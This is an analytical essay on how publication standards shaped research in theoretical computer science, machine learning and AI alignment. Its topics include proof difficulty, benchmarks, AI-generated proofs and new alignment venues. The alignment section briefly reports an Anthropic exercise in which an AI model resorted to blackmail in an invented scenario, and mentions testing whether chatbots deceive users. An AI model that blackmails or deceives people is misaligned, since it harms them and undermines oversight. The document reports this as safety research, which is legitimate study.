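Goldreich later tried to measure the change. For *On the status of intellectual values in TOC* (Goldreich, 2011), he read the introductions of STOC papers from four years, spending 20 to 30 minutes on a typical paper, and judged what motive a reader at the time would have seen in each. He classed the motive as intellectual if the paper studied one problem to understand a wider phenomenon, and as instrumental if it aimed at better performance in practice or tackled a problem mainly because it was hard. He also recorded whether the authors stated the motive and whether the paper explored new ground.

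| | 1983 | 1991 | 1998 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers read | 54 | 58 | 20 | 77 |
| Openly stated intellectual motive | 43% | 38% | 50% | 21% |
| Intellectual motive, stated or implied | 59% | 76% | 85% | 58% |
| Exploratory paper | 70% | 36% | 30% | 30% |
| Paper on a known open problem | 7% | 17% | 40% | 32% |

Goldreich concluded that curiosity and understanding had lost standing among theorists some time after 1998. Among exploratory papers alone, the share with openly stated motives also fell, from 55% in 1983 to 22% in 2007. But the share of papers with an intellectual motive, whether openly stated or not, was almost the same in both years, so authors may just have stopped explaining themselves. Goldreich considered this possibility and thought the silence was itself a bad sign, because it meant that theorists no longer expected each other to say why a problem mattered.

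He was frank about the weaknesses. He did all the reading himself, knew which year each paper came from, and began by believing that values were declining. When in doubt, he chose the classification that counted against his thesis, but he couldn't write down the rule he was using, so nobody else can check the counts. The 1998 column is based on 20 of 75 papers, so the true share of openly stated intellectual motives that year could easily have been anywhere from 30% to 70%.

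The table's lower rows are better evidence about redirection, and they don't support it. The share of exploratory papers fell from 70% to 36% between 1983 and 1991, when Goldreich himself thought intellectual motives were becoming more common. It then barely changed during the years in which he thought values had declined. If a growing taste for difficulty had driven theorists away from new questions, the fall should have come later. A more likely cause is that the field was maturing, since early exploratory work leaves open problems that later researchers try to solve.

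One small sign of the demand for hard proofs is that a few papers in 2007 studied a problem mainly because it was difficult, while Goldreich found none in the earlier years he read.

### What difficulty tells a reviewer

Gil Kalai, a mathematician who openly disagreed with the ten signers, explained the hard proofs differently. He thought the most important results in the field needed deep mathematics more often than they had twenty years before, so a committee that simply chose the most important papers would also be choosing difficult ones. He admired the ability to solve a hard problem by whatever means it takes. He also thought papers claiming a conceptual breakthrough should have to meet a high standard, since not all of them deliver one.

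Luca Trevisan thought that a conference devoted to new ideas would create an imbalance where there had been none, "penalizing the necessary, hard, and unglamorous technical work". Goldreich answered that he saw no danger of this in the near future and would fight it if he did.

Lee, who says he loves the intricacies of a hard proof, defended difficulty as evidence about something else. Theorists study simplified models of real problems, and anyone can invent a new model. If the old methods solve it after a small adjustment, the new model probably hasn't taught anybody much. In the comments he made up a paper to illustrate this. A company wants to move a satellite past a list of positions, pausing at each for a known average time to take pictures, and needs a route that keeps the total time low. This sounds new and useful. But any round trip uses exactly two links at each stop, so the author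 can add half of each stop's waiting time to every link that meets it:

new length of link = travel time + ½ × (wait at one end + wait at the other)

A route's length on the altered map is its travel time plus all the waiting, and a standard algorithm for shortest round trips finds a route at most 50% longer than the shortest. The paper has a good story but only about two lines of content. Mitzenmacher objected that nobody wanted STOC to accept papers like that. Lee agreed that it was an extreme case and said he only wanted reviewers to remain free to say that a new problem was trivial.

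Vadhan thought difficulty was unrelated to a paper's value and that reviewers should ask how much they learn from it. They may learn a lot from a difficult paper because of what it proves or the techniques it develops, not because it is difficult. Most theorists would probably accept this in principle, and it rules out the satellite paper just as Lee's test does. In practice, though, a committee of computer scientists often can't tell what a new model is worth. Another commenter on Aaronson's post asked how they were supposed to know whether a result would surprise economists or physicists. When committees don't know, they fall back on whether the proof is deep.

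Beame's account of what committees got wrong is more specific than Goldreich's, and I find it more convincing for that reason.

In his experience, committees were good at accepting papers that opened up a new class of problems. They were worse with papers that took a new approach to a known problem but only reproved known results. He had watched authors and committees hunt for a small improvement in such a paper to justify accepting it. If that was the usual failure, the norm affected how theorists attacked their questions more than which questions they chose.

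Daniel Golovin described a related experience. After a borderline rejection, he improved a paper's results, simplified its proofs, and sent it to a conference of equal or lower standing, where the reviewers liked it less. The second group of reviewers might have disliked the first version too, but a stronger paper with easier proofs shouldn't regularly do worse.

### Which papers did the committees miss?

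Sceptics kept asking for examples of rejected papers. One commenter under Lee's post wrote, "What 'conceptual' papers were ever being rejected?!" In January 2010 the blog Computational Complexity, which Fortnow writes with Bill Gasarch, invited readers to list innovative papers that STOC and FOCS had accepted or rejected.

A commenter signing as Noam suggested that most innovations in the field had appeared at two conferences, STOC and FOCS, and others replied with about a dozen exceptions. Noam thought that some of these, such as the paper behind Google's page ranking, belonged partly to another field and had naturally gone there. Others dated from before the two conferences became so dominant, or solved a famous problem and would have been accepted easily. That left one clear miss from the previous thirty years, the paper that began the study of what is now called the price of anarchy,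 which is how much worse a system performs when everyone in it acts selfishly. He didn't know whether it had ever been submitted to either conference.

Another commenter gave a definite example of a rejection. STOC had turned down without comment his paper on coordinating processors that run at different speeds. The paper appeared at a more specialised conference in 1988, and the journal version won a major prize in 2003.

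This list is short for a thirty-year period, but it could hardly have been long, because readers can name only the papers that became famous despite being rejected. Nobody would think of a good idea that was forgotten after its rejection, or one that its author dropped before writing it up. One reader also pointed out that eventual acceptance proves little if innovative papers needed more attempts than technical ones, and nobody supplied figures on the number of attempts.

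Whole subjects did leave the big theory conferences, STOC and FOCS. Peter Shor recalled that computational geometers, who study algorithms for shapes and distances, at first used their own conference for papers that STOC and FOCS had no room for. Within a few years, they found too few geometry papers and colleagues at the big conferences, and left together. Shor feared that algorithms researchers would follow. But he blamed the organizers' refusal to expand the conferences, not a preference for hard proofs.

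### A conference for ideas

The 2008 STOC committee had already tried to be more open to conceptual papers. Its members agreed on this beforehand and added a sentence to the call for papers encouraging work that broadens the reach of theory or raises important problems. According to Lee, they accepted 5 of 13 papers on congestion and game theory, and none of the 13 on metric embeddings, a mathematically demanding subject. The difference may reflect a change of taste, but it may also be luck. With an overall acceptance rate of about 25%, thirteen average papers would all be rejected about 2.5% of the time, and among many subjects one or two will do badly by chance in any given year.

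The sentence still appears almost unchanged in STOC's *Call for Papers* for 2026, along with a request that authors describe their "key technical and conceptual ideas". A committee can easily include encouraging words in a call without acting on them, so their continued presence isn't much evidence about what it accepts.

Other theorists, including Goldreich, started a new conference called Innovations in Computer Science, which first met in Beijing in January 2010 and is now called Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science (ITCS). Aaronson responded with *The Two-Conference Solution*, a mock peace plan that would give the "Technicians" and the "Conceptualists" separate conferences. One reader asked whether the new conference might become a ghetto for ideas.

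Beame thought the new conference did offer something different. To get into STOC or FOCS, a paper with a new concept usually had to prove that the concept was useful. The new conference didn't require this, so authors could publish the concept earlier. One author described a paper that suited it well. He had wanted to apply ideas about computer networks to molecules that assemble themselves, and had spent most of his time working out what question to ask and relatively little on the mathematics. Mihai, a commenter, was less impressed. He was already familiar with about ten of the accepted papers, and said that STOC, FOCS and a leading algorithms conference had rejected them all because they were weak, not because they were too innovative.

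Goldreich was disappointed for another reason. He thought the program looked very good and somewhat more conceptual, but felt that the committee had worked in the same competitive spirit as any other. He concluded that attitudes would change only if the organisers agreed more deeply on their goals.

ITCS will hold its eighteenth meeting in January 2027 and still calls for new concepts, new lines of inquiry and "a bold, even if preliminary, vision". It recently introduced a best paper award, the kind of prize that Goldreich cited in 2009 as evidence of too much competition. Nobody seems to have compared the papers it published with those at STOC and FOCS, or repeated Goldreich's reading for any year after 2007. So it is unclear whether ITCS led theorists to publish work they would otherwise have abandoned, or mostly gave them a better venue for papers they would have published elsewhere.

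### When machines supply the hard proofs

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts produced by an AI model, with full or partial solutions to 372 open mathematical problems. One proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no efficient algorithm can do even slightly better than a standard method. On his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, Aaronson quoted messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for her whole career. She found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help".

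Seven weeks later, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs, on the same day, of a conjecture about algebraic computation that had been open since the late 1970s. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, also discussed a new paper by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song on minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The paper's method finds one without random choices, in time proportional to the size of the network, which theorists had wanted for decades. Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that they had verified, simplified and clarified them.

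A year earlier, such a paper would have shown that its authors were exceptionally able. Akerlof gave that signal as one reason why a profession favours hard research, but it disappears when a machine does the difficult part. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) asks whether departments would now be rewarding good prompting and access to the more expensive models.

Lee's reason is harder to dismiss. Reviewers could still ask whether a result follows easily from known methods, and could even test this by giving the problem to a model. But if they began to reject whatever a model can prove from a single prompt, they would again be judging papers by difficulty, now measured against models. Theorists would look for problems that models can't yet solve, whether or not those problems matter, and which problems qualified would change with every new model.

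Vadhan's test, which values a paper by what people learn from it, holds up best, though it has the odd consequence that a proof nobody can read has little value until someone explains it. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, go further. They argue that a theorem becomes knowledge only after people have read, criticised and absorbed it, and they call OpenAI's release an "industrial pollution" that uses up limited human attention. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, is more hopeful. He has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in these papers could do many things with them.

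On both views, explanation is more valuable than it was. In the 2008 discussion, Greg Kuperberg suggested rewarding "janitorial papers", which tidy up a messy subject without promising a breakthrough. A committee looking for difficulty would pass over such papers, but Khanna and his coauthors describe their own contribution in similar terms. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, expects people to produce readable accounts of the OpenAI proofs eventually, and notes that Fortnow got a better-written version of the Unique Games proof by asking another company's model for one. So machines may take over some of the explaining too.

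AI may make conceptual contributions easier to produce as well as technical ones, but judgement about which ideas are worth having remains scarce. Moshkovitz imagined a future that is "heavenly if you have vision/creative ideas" for AI to check and carry out. By her own account, however, the Unique Games proof relies on a completely new and bizarre construction, and the spanning-tree paper credits AI with the ideas as well as the details.

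### New rules for conferences and hiring

Fortnow predicted in Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025) that software would soon check proofs, so that referees could spend more of their time deciding whether a model, theorem or technique deserved publication. Checking has become easier. Authors submitting to STOC 2026 could first have an AI tool look for errors, according to Google Research's *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists*. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) reports a search of mathematics papers for counterexamples to their claims, which found major errors in 6% of 656 papers posted before August 2026 and 1.5% of 137 posted in August and September. The second figure represents two papers, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

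But AI also makes theorems easier to prove and write up, and Fortnow is certain that this leads to more papers. Even before AI, he writes, students and young professors had been publishing many more papers, often just good enough for a conference to accept. Proofs and Prompts says that papers are becoming easy to produce but still take a lot of work to referee.

If conferences receive more papers for the same number of places, Fortnow's old argument becomes stronger, and committees will rely more on whatever is easiest to judge. He quotes the rules for STOC 2027 in Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026). They limit each author to five submissions and require authors to post the paper publicly, disclose substantive use of AI, and record a 20-to-30-minute video explaining the work and what is new in it. Reviewers may use AI if the authors consent. The conference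 will also show reviewers the authors' names, which it had hidden since 2023.

Fortnow wants the field to stop praising complicated proofs and concentrate on ideas, but he quotes no rule that requests this of reviewers. The video may help indirectly, because an author has to explain the point in plain speech. Restoring the names could have the opposite effect. A commenter in 2008 had complained that people judged conceptual papers largely by who wrote them, and now that difficulty is a less useful guide, reviewers could easily turn to reputation instead.

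Disclosure raises a similar problem. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) wants journals and conferences to require detailed accounts of how authors used AI, to protect the integrity of the field. In *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, Gasarch (2026) asks what a reviewer should do with such an account, since as he understands it STOC won't hold AI use against a paper. The information matters a great deal to someone judging the author but is of little use to a reviewer who cares only about what a paper teaches.

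A group of theory faculty has proposed that hiring departments consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, and test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands them. Fortnow recommends the guidelines and asks why it took AI to put quality over quantity. Researchers who can show a department only three papers have less reason to write ten safe ones, so the limit might affect their choice of problems more than anything in the STOC rules.

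## Did proof standards, and then benchmarks, redirect machine learning?

Theoretical computer scientists may soon need to judge papers by something other than hard proofs. Machine learning researchers made a similar change long ago. In the 1990s, many of them prized methods with mathematical guarantees, but researchers now rely mainly on *benchmarks*, which are fixed test sets and scores for ranking competing methods.

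Machine learning researchers once neglected neural networks, the method behind almost all of today's AI. Slow computers and small datasets are a better explanation than the usual one, that reviewers preferred methods with provable guarantees. There is stronger evidence that benchmarks narrowed the field, though mostly in the methods researchers developed rather than the problems they worked on.

### Why some methods came with guarantees

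A learning program contains adjustable numbers, called weights. A researcher trains it by searching for the weights that give the smallest error on a set of examples. The usual search changes the weights a little in whichever direction reduces the error, and stops when no small change helps.

In a *convex* problem, no setting of the weights has a lower error than the one where this search stops. A problem is convex if, for any two settings, the setting halfway between them has an error no higher than the average of the two. Suppose a better setting did exist. The setting halfway to it would also have a lower error than the stopping point, and so would the setting halfway to that one, and so on until there was an improvement right next to the stopping point. But the search stops only when there is no such improvement, so the better setting can't exist.

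Support vector machines, the best known of the *kernel methods*, have this property. A support vector machine separates two categories of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. A kernel is a formula that measures how similar two examples are, and it allows a curved boundary while keeping the search convex.

Even a tiny neural network lacks the property. Take one that multiplies its input by a weight *u* and then by a weight *v*, and suppose it should turn 1 into 1. Its error is

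(uv − 1)²

The network makes no error when both weights are 1 or both are −1. Halfway between those settings, both weights are 0 and the error is 1, so the problem isn't convex. A search that adjusted one weight at a time would get stuck there, because changing either weight alone leaves the output at 0. Nobody could prove that training a real network would find good weights, and researchers often needed several attempts to train one.

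Theorists also proved limits on how often some methods would make mistakes on unseen examples. Either kind of guarantee serves as a standard of rigour because it supports a claim about how a method will behave. But a method with a guarantee is not necessarily more accurate than one without. Although a support vector machine finds the best boundary of its kind, a neural network with imperfect weights may still be better at recognising cats.

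### Did reviewers hold neural networks back?

Counts of papers show that interest in neural networks fell at about the time we would expect if proof standards had redirected the field. *Timeline* (2012) traced topics at NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference, and dated the start of its kernel research to three papers in 1996. *Topic Space Trajectories* (2020), which covers machine learning papers from 1987 to 2018, found that neural networks began as one of the largest topics, lost ground while support vector machines, a kernel method, were becoming popular, and later recovered.

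The later counts fit the story less well. *Clustering and Model Selection via Penalized Likelihood for Different-sized Categorical Data Vectors* (2017) found that support vector machines peaked at NIPS in the late 1990s and then declined, while research on neural network architecture continued to decline. If one method had just been replacing the other, neural network research should have partly recovered as support vector machines declined. Bayesian methods, which also have attractive statistical properties, rose instead, so a general preference for theory could still be part of the explanation.

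Counts of published papers leave out the ones reviewers rejected. We would also need rejection rates for papers on neural networks and on kernels, but there don't seem to be any for those years, so the evidence is mostly recollection. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson remembers "a lot of stigma around deep learning" (work on neural networks with many layers). Like the theorists' stories of rejected papers, such memories come mainly from people whose ideas later succeeded.

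Ali Rahimi is a more useful witness because he was on the other side. In 2017 he and Ben Recht accepted an award for their 2007 work on training support vector machines efficiently. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, report that the two recalled that the "NeurIPS rigor police" had kept them honest about what they could prove. So reviewers did care about guarantees and made authors prove claims about their own algorithms, but that doesn't show they refused papers about other people's.

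The main conferences can't have excluded neural networks completely. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) notes that NeurIPS and another leading conference, ICML, published much of the work on which deep learning was built. Researchers couldn't have turned to ICLR, the specialist deep learning conference, while neural networks were out of favor, because it began in 2013, just after deep learning's great public success.

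### The case for data and computing

That success came in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet beat every rival by more than ten percentage points in a competition to label the objects in photographs. As Koch and Peterson point out, its design was nearly identical to that of LeNet, a network Yann LeCun had built in 1989. The main difference was size, with about 10,000 weights in LeNet and 60 million in AlexNet.

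Nobody could have trained a network 6,000 times larger in 1989, because ordinary processors were too slow and custom chips cost too much. In 2007 Andrew Ng and his students showed that graphics chips made for video games could greatly speed up training. The photographs came from ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million images that researchers paid large numbers of people online to label. Other methods gained much less from the new chips and data.

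The lack of proofs does not seem to have been the main obstacle to research on neural networks. That research grew rapidly in 2013, after AlexNet, even though nobody could prove any more about AlexNet than about LeNet. Reviewers were evidently willing to accept a method without guarantees once it was much more accurate than its rivals. Before that, the leading methods had been about equally accurate, so it made sense to prefer the one that was easier to train and to reason about.

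The norm could still have caused some delay. Five years passed between Ng's demonstration and AlexNet, and a more sympathetic field might have used them better. It might also have looked for faster chips and bigger datasets sooner. But once the ingredients were available, reviewers could have delayed the field by only a few years, not the two decades that the story suggests.

### How a score became the standard

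Benchmarks became common because DARPA, the US defence research agency, lost patience after decades of paying for AI research without a good way to tell whether it was working. Speech recognition had an especially poor reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared its appeal to that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline".

In 1985 a DARPA manager, Allen Sears, proposed a speech recognition competition. Every team would run its program on the same unseen recordings, the program that transcribed the most words correctly would win the grant, and all teams would have to share their methods. The first contest, in 1987, had two entrants. One program followed rules written by experts, and the other used a statistical model that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical model won narrowly that year and clearly the next, against more competitors.

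*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists the four parts of such a test: something to predict, a dataset split into training and evaluation examples, a scoring method, and a public ranking. Researchers soon built their own. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recounts how David Aha, a graduate student, created a repository at Irvine, California, that let anyone download standard datasets. Bell Labs researchers released MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in 1993. Over time, according to Koch and Peterson, a record score replaced theoretical novelty as a requirement, though not the only one, for acceptance at the leading conferences.

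The proof standard and the benchmark standard overlapped throughout the 1990s and 2000s, when an author might need both a good score and some theory to explain it.

Benchmarks settled the dispute between rules and statistics in speech recognition after years of argument had failed to. They also let students test ideas against the best methods without paying to collect data. Because everyone could check the same number, a method could win even if respected researchers disliked it. Wilson thinks that without ImageNet, the field would probably not have accepted deep learning until many years later. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) grants most of the critics' case but still calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". The gains from this line of research are hard to dispute, since the AI systems now proving theorems by the hundred are neural networks.

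### What benchmarks crowded out

Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people and counted papers on five approaches to AI among 90,000 published at 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018. Until about 2012, several approaches were popular at different times. After that, the number of papers on deep learning rose sharply, while the number on each of the others stayed roughly level. Because the field was growing very fast, the other approaches became a much smaller part of it.

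Some argue that benchmarks encouraged researchers to keep building on neural networks instead of developing alternatives. If a paper needs a record score, the safest plan is to start from the current record holder and improve it slightly. From 2013 the record holder was nearly always a neural network, and the surest way to improve it was to make it bigger. A researcher with a promising but immature alternative would have had to publish worse scores for years.

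Benchmarks alone can't have narrowed the field, because they had been spreading for a quarter of a century before 2013. Over that time the field stayed varied because no approach was far ahead. It narrowed when cheap computing and large datasets gave one approach a lasting lead, and companies with plenty of both then reinforced the shift. In 2022 Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion on AI research, compared with just over $6 billion from the US government. Spending on that scale would probably have drawn researchers towards large networks even if benchmark scores had never mattered at conferences.

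It, too, mainly narrowed the range of methods. Researchers kept working on translation, speech and vision, with far better results than before. To find redirection in this report's sense, we have to look for questions that a single accuracy score discourages.

One such question is how much a program can learn from few examples. Early papers often included a *learning curve*, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, and authors could earn credit for methods that learned well from little data. Koch and Peterson found that tables of final scores have largely replaced these graphs. In such a table, a method that reaches 90% accuracy after 100 examples and 92% after a million looks worse than one that needs the full million to reach 93%.

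The choice of datasets also affected which problems researchers studied. *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012) complained that the Irvine repository had led researchers to put too much effort into sorting examples into categories and predicting quantities, at the expense of other problems. The complaint predates the deep learning boom, which suggests that benchmarks were already influencing some research by then. The paper also cites a journal editor who had objected in 1992 that researchers reported accuracy on the standard datasets without regard to any larger task.

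### A few datasets from a few places

*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) measured how far researchers relied on the same datasets. The data came from Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine learning papers and the datasets they use. The main analysis covered 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as recognising faces or judging whether a review is favourable.

They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if researchers on a task use all its datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020 the coefficient for the median task was 0.60. A task with five datasets would have that coefficient if the datasets accounted for 58%, 20%, 10%, 8% and 4% of the uses.

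After adjusting for the size and age of each task, they estimated that concentration rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. In the five-dataset example, that is roughly equivalent to the most popular dataset going from 49% to 58% of uses. The rise was smaller in research on language.

Researchers also often used datasets built for other tasks. In the median task, 58% of papers did so, and in computer vision the figure was 72%. Only about 7% of papers on generating images used data designed for that purpose. Many new datasets were available, but most researchers didn't adopt them. Across all tasks, datasets from just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

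The median Gini coefficient and the twelve institutions show how a small group could influence what a whole field works on, but not that the field would otherwise have worked on something better. Koch and colleagues accept that some concentration is healthy, because researchers need to test methods on the same data to compare them, and some datasets are too expensive for most universities to build. Their figures also begin in 2015, long after benchmarks became the norm, so they don't allow a before-and-after comparison.

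Researchers who concentrate on a few test sets can also misjudge what they have learned. *Position* (2026), which argues that the field should judge papers by their ideas, cites evidence that the winning method often depends on the choice of test set, and that random variation between training runs can be larger than the improvement a paper reports. If so, some researchers have given up other questions to pursue differences that don't exist.

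### Rahimi, LeCun and the meaning of rigour

Machine learning papers still included mathematics after benchmark scores replaced proofs as the standard, but it was often decorative. *Position* repeats Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt's 2018 complaint that authors use complicated notation more to obscure than to clarify. An author might prove a theorem about a simplified version of a method and print it next to a table of scores for the real one. The theorem does not explain why the scores went up, but it may still impress a reviewer who treats difficulty as a sign of ability.

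In the 2017 speech that recalled the rigor police, Rahimi and Recht also compared deep learning to alchemy, because researchers made networks work by trial and error, without understanding how the networks learned or reached their decisions. According to Koch and Peterson, LeCun was furious, but he objected to the idea that theory should come first, not to the description. He wrote that sticking to methods you can analyse while ignoring ones that work better is like looking for lost keys "under the street light" when you know you dropped them elsewhere.

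LeCun was making the same argument as the critics of economics, and he was also defending the method he had spent his career on. But later results largely support him. If researchers had waited for proofs, they would still lack much of what neural networks can now do.

LeCun's answer doesn't resolve Rahimi's complaint, because LeCun was talking about which methods to use, while Rahimi and Recht were asking whether anyone understood them. A conference could publish both a network that works for unknown reasons and a careful experiment that finds one of the reasons, even if the experiment breaks no records. Requiring every paper to have a top score makes the experiment hard to publish, just as requiring every paper to have a guarantee would have excluded the network.

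In *Rigor in AI*, Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) want to change what "rigour" covers. They say AI researchers usually mean that a paper applies its methods correctly, tests them on large benchmarks and compares them with enough competing methods. Such a paper can still be worthless. Their example is research that tries to predict whether people are criminals from photographs of their faces. Following every statistical rule would not make the results sound, because the work assumes that character shows in the face.

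"Rigor in AI" proposes six kinds of rigour. A researcher should use correct methods, justify the background assumptions, state the values behind the work, define the concepts, report findings clearly and claim no more than the evidence supports. Reviewers would then have to ask whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests, which many reviewers don't do now.

Part of the proposal by Olteanu and colleagues concerns the importance of a problem rather than how well a claim is supported. They want researchers to explain why a problem deserves attention and whose problems get priority. Asking for this is a good idea, but calling the answers "rigour" could hide the trade-off between rigour and importance. It could also give reviewers new reasons to reject unfamiliar work. One trend that worried Olteanu and colleagues was "growing pockets of research motivated by hypothetical, speculative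 settings", which would also describe early work on any problem that hasn't happened yet.

### When AI is the tool

Scientists in other fields now use machine learning, which may affect the questions they choose even if journals' demands don't change. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI, and found 310,957 among 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology from 1980 to 2025.

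Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and led their first project 1.37 years earlier. To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues used a program that places papers in an abstract space, with papers on similar subjects close together. A sample of AI papers covered 4.63% less of this space than a sample of other papers. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

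That figure compares two groups of papers and doesn't measure a decline over time, although *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that AI shrinks the range of topics scientists study, and the original study's abstract uses similar words. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so they could be much narrower than the rest and barely affect the range of science as a whole. Papers that share a technique may also look alike partly because they describe it in the same words. It would help to know whether papers using, say, electron microscopes are just as clustered.

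Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish cause and effect, but they looked for reasons why scientists use AI on some topics and not others. The amount of available data mattered a lot, while a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding hardly mattered.

That suggests an effect of the tool rather than of a publication norm. More than 99% of the papers didn't use AI, so journals weren't requiring it. Scientists seem to have taken a method that needs data to where data was plentiful, as one would expect even if editors had no preference for AI. Changing the rules for reviewers wouldn't do much to fix a shortage of data, but paying someone to collect it might.

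A norm could still develop, since the rewards for using AI are large. *From inference to prediction* (2026) reports that since 2015 the use of deep learning has grown faster than scientific output as a whole, while the use of linear and logistic regression has stagnated or grown more slowly than output. Scientists use deep learning mainly to predict outcomes, and regression more often to explain them. If reviewers came to treat an accurate prediction as a sufficient answer, scientists would have less reason to ask why something happens. Counts of how often each method is used don't show whether reviewers have begun to do so.

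AI tools can also broaden research by supplying data that neglected subjects lack. In July 2021 biologists gained access to hundreds of thousands of protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold2, many for proteins whose structure nobody had worked out by experiment. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that basic research on proteins without a known structure then grew by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. They found no sign so far that early-stage drug development has followed.

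## Which alignment questions do current standards favour?

According to the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), alignment researchers look for ways to make AI systems do what people want without causing other harm, and to keep people in charge of them. Much of their work concerns systems more capable than today's, because methods that work on current models may fail on later ones.

The dispute over standards is sharper in alignment than in the rest of machine learning. Anyone with access to a current model can experiment on it now, but nobody can experiment on a system that doesn't exist yet, so a venue that requires experiments favours questions about the present. No published study seems to show that this has changed what alignment researchers study. The evidence is better on which alignment questions AI agents can now answer cheaply, and nearly all of it is from 2026.

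### Where alignment research appears

Alignment papers appear at machine learning conferences and their workshops, in reports from AI companies, on online forums and, since 2026, in a dedicated journal. The journal's founders, who have an incentive to find fault with the other venues, wrote the most complete comparison of them all.

*An alignment journal: features and policies* says that machine learning conferences publish some strong safety work but put short-term capabilities ahead of long-term understanding. Conference reviewers come from a restricted pool, work in a rush, and often have little use for research outside conventional computer science. In *An alignment journal: coming soon*, the managing editors, MacKinlay and Riedel, give the example of a careful paper that has poor prospects at a conference because it doesn't improve a capability score on a widely accepted benchmark. They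 give no rejection rates and name no rejected papers, saying only that foundational work is "commonly reported" to be under-served. This is weaker evidence than the list of missed papers that theoretical computer scientists drew up in 2010.

Workshops sometimes take such work, but they filter it poorly and don't offer a formal publication that counts towards a job. AI companies publish many of their experiments as technical reports and blog posts. No outside referee has to approve these, so a company can apply whatever standard it likes. Forums such as the Alignment Forum require even less, and an author can post an argument about superintelligent systems without any data and have it online the same day. A few posts attract close scrutiny, but most get no deep review from experts.

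Conceptual work that a conference rejects can therefore still be published elsewhere, as case reports were in medicine. But a hiring committee, or a researcher in another field, can't easily tell whether anyone competent has checked it.

### A journal with a different standard

The Alignment Journal began by inviting selected authors to submit and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. According to *The Alignment Journal: organization, personnel and scope*, a submission should make a claim whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". The submission could be a theorem, a proof that something is impossible, or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". Experiments are welcome if they test such a claim.

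A paper must also advance understanding, and it should be the most valuable thing that at least some alignment researchers could read now. The journal therefore makes importance an explicit condition, judged by other alignment researchers. The founders plan to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper, and to publish each accepted paper alongside a reviewer's guide to its strengths, its caveats and who should read it.

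The editors also say they will decline some papers without review, including benchmark papers, model evaluations without a theoretical advance, and training techniques that authors justify mainly by performance. This would exclude a good share of what AI companies publish. Those papers can be published elsewhere, so nobody is much worse off. But the journal won't take work already published at a conference unless it has been substantially expanded, so an author may have to decide early which standard to write for.

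The journal favours questions that can be stated formally, and its organisers have their own reasons to avoid softer ones. In a comment on the launch announcement, a reader argued that most of the key questions in alignment are philosophical and asked whether the journal would take speculative philosophy. One of the organisers replied that they could review a subject only if they had a good editor for it, and added, "Even a slight perception of softness could hurt us in the beginning." Akerlof attributed economists' neglect of soft subjects to a similar concern for standing. But the organiser also wrote that there was no point in a journal that excluded the work that mattered.

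### Has anyone measured a shift?

Nobody seems to have counted alignment topics by venue, as Torreblanca and colleagues' companion study did for political science. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* may be the closest thing to a census. It catalogues the year's work, partly by listing what each large laboratory produced. It shows what people worked on, but not what they dropped or where they tried to publish.

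The timing test would be hard to apply even with good counts, because no alignment venue introduced a demand for experiments on a particular date. The demand also grew as models improved. Ten years ago nobody could have usefully tested whether a chatbot deceives its users under pressure, because no chatbot was good enough to make the question interesting. We would expect better models alone to produce a shift from arguments to experiments.

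Funders and audiences also influence which alignment questions researchers study. UK AISI's Alignment Project, which began in July 2025, has raised £27 million and made its first 60 awards, and a fund of that size can change what a small field studies, whatever referees think. Some researchers were writing for policymakers rather than referees. Anthropic ran a well-known exercise in which an AI model resorted to blackmail in an invented scenario. A member of the company's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers" (quoted in Willison, 2026). That aim gives researchers a reason, unrelated to publication norms, to study present models and prefer vivid results.

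The dose test looks more promising because many alignment researchers write both forum posts and conference papers, and someone could compare the topics they choose for each. If the conference standard is changing what they study, questions about future systems should be less common in their papers than in their posts, and the gap should be widest among people who still need a job.

### The case for studying what nobody can test yet

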